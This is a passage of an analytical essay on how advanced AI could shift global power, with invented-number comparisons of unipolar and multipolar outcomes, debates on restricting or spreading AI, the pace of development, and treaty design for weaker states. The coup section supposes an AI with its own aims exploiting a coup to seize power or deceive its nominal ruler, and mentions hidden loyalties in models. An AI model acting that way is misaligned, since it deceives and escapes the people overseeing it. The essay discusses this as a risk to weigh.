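Forethought lists several benefits of keeping middle powers strong:

- If one country's political system failed, others could survive.
- There would probably be more democracies.
- Middle powers would want the United States to remain a democracy with competing AI companies, because such a country would be a better ally and supplier.
- Different countries could try different ways of governing a society with superintelligence.
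- Middle powers could press the United States and China to slow down.
- Governments that have to bargain tend to appeal to values that others share.

The dangers are fewer but serious. War would be more likely, and countries might race to hand power to unsafe AI. It would also be harder to stop anyone from making biological weapons. Even persuading middle powers to take superintelligence seriously could speed up its development.

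Most of these benefits would go first to rich democracies such as Britain and Japan. A country like Malawi would gain less directly, though it would have more possible sponsors, which Monteiro thinks small countries lack when there is only one superpower.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a lone leader would be worth 10 to the weak if it were benign and −100 if it were cruel. Several powers would be worth 6 in peace and −100 if they fought a major war. All these numbers are invented. If the risk of war is 3%, several powers are worth on average

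$0.97 \times 6 + 0.03 \times (-100) = 2.82$

If the lone leader's risk of being cruel is $q$, it is worth

$10(1-q) - 100q = 10 - 110q$

The lone leader is therefore better for the weak on average only if $q$ is below about 6.5%. Herd's range of 1–10% includes values on both sides of that threshold, and the lone leader is worth 8.9 at 1% and −1 at 10%. The threshold also depends on how likely the several powers are to fight.

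| Risk of war among several powers | A lone leader is better on average if its risk of cruelty is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6% |
| 3% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 20% | 23% |

Someone who cared only about avoiding the worst outcome, −100, would choose the arrangement less likely to produce it. If having several powers carried a 3% risk of war, that person would accept a lone leader only if the leader's risk of cruelty were below 3%. At 5%, a lone leader would have the better average, 4.5 against 2.82, but a higher chance of disaster.

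A stricter rule ignores probabilities and compares only how bad the worst cases are. Both are −100 here, so the rule ranks the two options equally. But if cruelty were scored −101, the rule would favour several powers even if the chance of cruelty were one in a million. That seems too strict to guide a real decision.

The two disasters are probably not equally bad. People who survive a war can rebuild, while a cruel ruler with a superintelligence might stay in power for ever. If cruelty were worth −300, a lone leader would be better on average only if its risk of cruelty were below about 2.3%. The harm from a war that killed nearly everyone would be permanent too, so war might also deserve a lower value. Nobody can estimate either risk to within a few percentage points. That uncertainty is a good reason not to create a lone leader on purpose, because the choice would be so hard to reverse.

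### Restricting AI or spreading it

People who want to restrict powerful AI argue that a government can inspect a handful of developers but not millions of users. They also think some AI will help its users make weapons capable of killing millions, and that one malicious user would be enough to cause that many deaths. Suppose five groups have such an AI and each has a 1% chance of misusing it in a given year. The chance that at least one misuses it is about 5%. If a million people have it, each with a one-in-a-million chance of misusing it, that figure rises to about 63%.

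AI that can improve itself would add to the danger, because a weak owner might become strong. Herd compares such AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear bomb. In an earlier essay, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Herd argued that if many groups had such AI, whoever attacked first would probably win, so vicious groups would beat those that hoped for peace.

Those who want to spread AI think people are safer when they have some power of their own. cousin_it points out that India had famines that killed millions under British rule and has had none on that scale since independence. He also expects defences to improve alongside weapons. Another person's AI could find a cure for a virus made in a basement, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. Ordinary people could also use their AI for self-reliance and small-scale resistance to those in power.

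Another participant objects that this works only if defence beats attack for every weapon that a small group could build. cousin_it replies that such weapons have not been getting easier to make, since building nuclear weapons still takes a powerful country. That reply is less convincing for engineered diseases. Even if someone finds a cure quickly, poor countries may get it last. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a COVID-19 vaccine.

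Restriction also becomes more problematic as AI gets cheaper to run. Herd expects that governments could prevent every dangerous use only by monitoring everyone, which would give enormous power to whoever did the monitoring.

Herd and cousin_it agree on more than their positions suggest. Both would rather that nobody built a superintelligence that simply obeys its owner, and Herd doesn't want to restrict today's open-weight models or the next generation. Companies already sell AI to most people who can pay while blocking some dangerous uses. Governments could similarly make most AI widely available and restrict only the most dangerous abilities, though someone would still have to decide which those are.

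### Human coups and AI takeover

Restricting access to advanced AI protects weaker states and people only if those who keep access don't use it to seize power. Some researchers who study AI-enabled coups think the risk of such coups is about as important as the risk of AI takeover and much more neglected.

Critics reply that preventing coups could be a mistake if a human takeover would prevent an AI takeover and be far less bad. Suppose a human takeover would do 1 unit of harm and an AI takeover would do 10. If there were a 20% risk of AI takeover without a coup, the expected harm would be 2 units, so a coup that removed this risk would be less harmful.

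But a coup might not remove the risk. The plotters would have to trust AI to do most of the work, and they couldn't use many people to check on it because most people would oppose the plot. An AI with aims of its own could hardly ask for a better opportunity. It could keep the power for itself, or let the new ruler believe he was in charge for as long as he was useful. If a coup still left a 15% chance that AI would end up in control, its average cost would be

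$0.85 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 10 = 2.35$

That is worse than no coup. With these invented numbers, a coup would be less bad only if it cut the risk of AI takeover to below about 11%.

Many safeguards help against both dangers. For example, an audit for hidden loyalties in a model may find them whether a person planted them or they arose by accident. But preventing a coup in the leading country does less for people outside it, because they have no vote there even without a coup.

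### Slower or faster

A slower pace would give governments time to set up laws, alliances and inspections, and in Powell's model a gradual shift in power is less likely to cause war. Delay would also keep the leaders in AI dependent on workers, soldiers and foreign chips for longer.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for companies and governments to coordinate how fast AI advances. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump said the United States would not slow down.

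People who want to go faster argue that AI will bring new medicines and higher incomes, so each year of delay harms poor people. About 4.8 million children under five died in 2023, according to the UN. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of these deaths, a year's delay would mean about 480,000 more children die. To save as many lives on average, the delay would have to reduce the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War by about 0.7 percentage points.

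This argument deserves more attention than it usually gets from people who favour delay. But most of these children die of causes that doctors already know how to prevent or treat, such as pneumonia, diarrhoea and malaria. They need clinics, nurses and cheap drugs more than stronger AI models, and a pause in training those models wouldn't stop clinics from using the ones that exist. Delay would harm the poor most where progress depends on a new discovery, such as a much better malaria vaccine.

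Supporters of speed also argue that a country that slows down will lose to one that doesn't. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines a version of this argument in which countries drop safety rules to win. This version rests on the assumptions that a lead in AI lasts, that rules slow developers down a great deal, and that winning without rules makes a country safer. Abiri rejects all three. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and that investors often prefer clear rules. He also expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and biological weapons more likely.

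His claim that leads don't last is less certain now than when he made it, because AI has sped up research at Anthropic and companies keep some of their best models to themselves. His point about rules also doesn't settle whether to slow down, because a deliberate slowdown is meant to delay developers. If good safety rules delay them only a little, governments should keep those rules.

Forethought wants middle powers to demand a pause if the United States seems close to dominating the world. It calls a pause a stopgap, because someone will eventually build superintelligence, and it expects the United States to refuse if the risk of losing control of the AI looks low. A pause could still help if governments use the time well. For example, chips that let other countries verify how they are being used may take several more years to develop, and a pause could allow them to be ready before the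 United States pulls far ahead.

### Agreeing now or later

Two countries that don't know which of them will lead may both want a promise that the winner will share. Suppose the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing, unless they agree beforehand that the winner will hand over 20. Extra wealth usually matters less to those who already have a lot, so let the value of an amount be its square root. A country that gives itself a chance $p$ of winning prefers to agree if

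$p\sqrt{80} + (1-p)\sqrt{20} > p\sqrt{100}$

If both countries think they have an even chance of winning, the agreement is worth 6.7 to each, compared with 5 without it. But a country that thinks its chance is more than about 81% will refuse. The best time to agree is therefore while both sides are unsure, and two overconfident governments could fail to agree even if the race was close.

This argument works less well for the weakest states. Everyone, including Malawi, knows that Malawi won't win, so nobody needs insurance from it. The United States and China could reach an agreement that was fair to each other but offered nothing to anyone else, unless other countries used their leverage to be included.

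The main reason to wait is that nobody knows what an agreement will have to cover. O'Keefe points out in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* that the prospect of enormous change makes early agreements both more valuable and harder to write. The parties may know the possible outcomes but not which one will happen, or they may not even know what is possible. The result may also be unfamiliar to them, like a country they have never visited.

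O'Keefe's solution is for parties to agree now to be bound by certain later decisions, within limits set in advance. The simplest way to do this is an option contract. A landowner might accept $100 to keep open, for 30 days, an offer to sell a plot for $5,000. A poorer country could similarly buy the right to rent a fixed amount of computing power in 2035, and decide nearer the time whether to use it.

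An agreement can also set a standard instead of a precise duty, but the standard has to be measurable. An American court enforced a promise to market books with "due professional skill and competence" because it could measure the marketing against the publishing industry's standards. Another court refused to enforce a promise by an author and a publisher to use their "best efforts" to agree on a new contract, because it had nothing to measure those efforts against. A promise to share AI "fairly" would probably fail for the same reason. A promise to give foreign companies the same terms as American ones would be much easier to judge. But *The Continent of International Law* (2016) argues that governments often choose vague wording deliberately and still expect it to influence what states do.

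The parties can also promise to renegotiate. Under a 1994 model agreement for oil exploration in Qatar, if new laws or customs duties hurt the contractor's finances, both sides had to seek a solution that restored the original balance. But some tribunals have held that a duty to negotiate does not oblige the parties to agree. Weaker states would do better to name an arbitrator who can make a binding decision if the talks fail.

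A state that leads in AI might claim that the world had changed so much that its old promises no longer counted. Treaty law allows this only after a fundamental change that the parties didn't foresee, and O'Keefe found no court case in which the argument had succeeded. No state can use the argument to escape a treaty that sets a boundary, which should reassure countries worried about their territory. If the parties write into a treaty that AI may transform the world economy, the leading state will find it harder to claim later that nobody foresaw this.

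These tools can keep the meaning of an agreement clear, but they can't make a much stronger state obey it. Contract law works because courts have power over both parties, and no court would have power over a state with a decisive strategic advantage. Later governments would also have to keep cooperating. Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, lists AI safety among the problems that need continuous effort from future governments.

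The 1994 agreement between the United States and North Korea shows what can happen when the main rewards come late. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two nuclear reactors years later. *Designing Treaties with Adversaries* argues that each side expected the other to cheat and protected itself in advance. Congress delayed, and North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium. The agreement collapsed within about nine years, and North Korea never got its reactors.

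An early agreement on AI would be safer if both sides gave and received something every year. Weaker states could ask for computing power and trained engineers from the start, as well as shared controls on each new generation of chips. If the leading side stopped cooperating, the weaker states would at least keep what they had already received.
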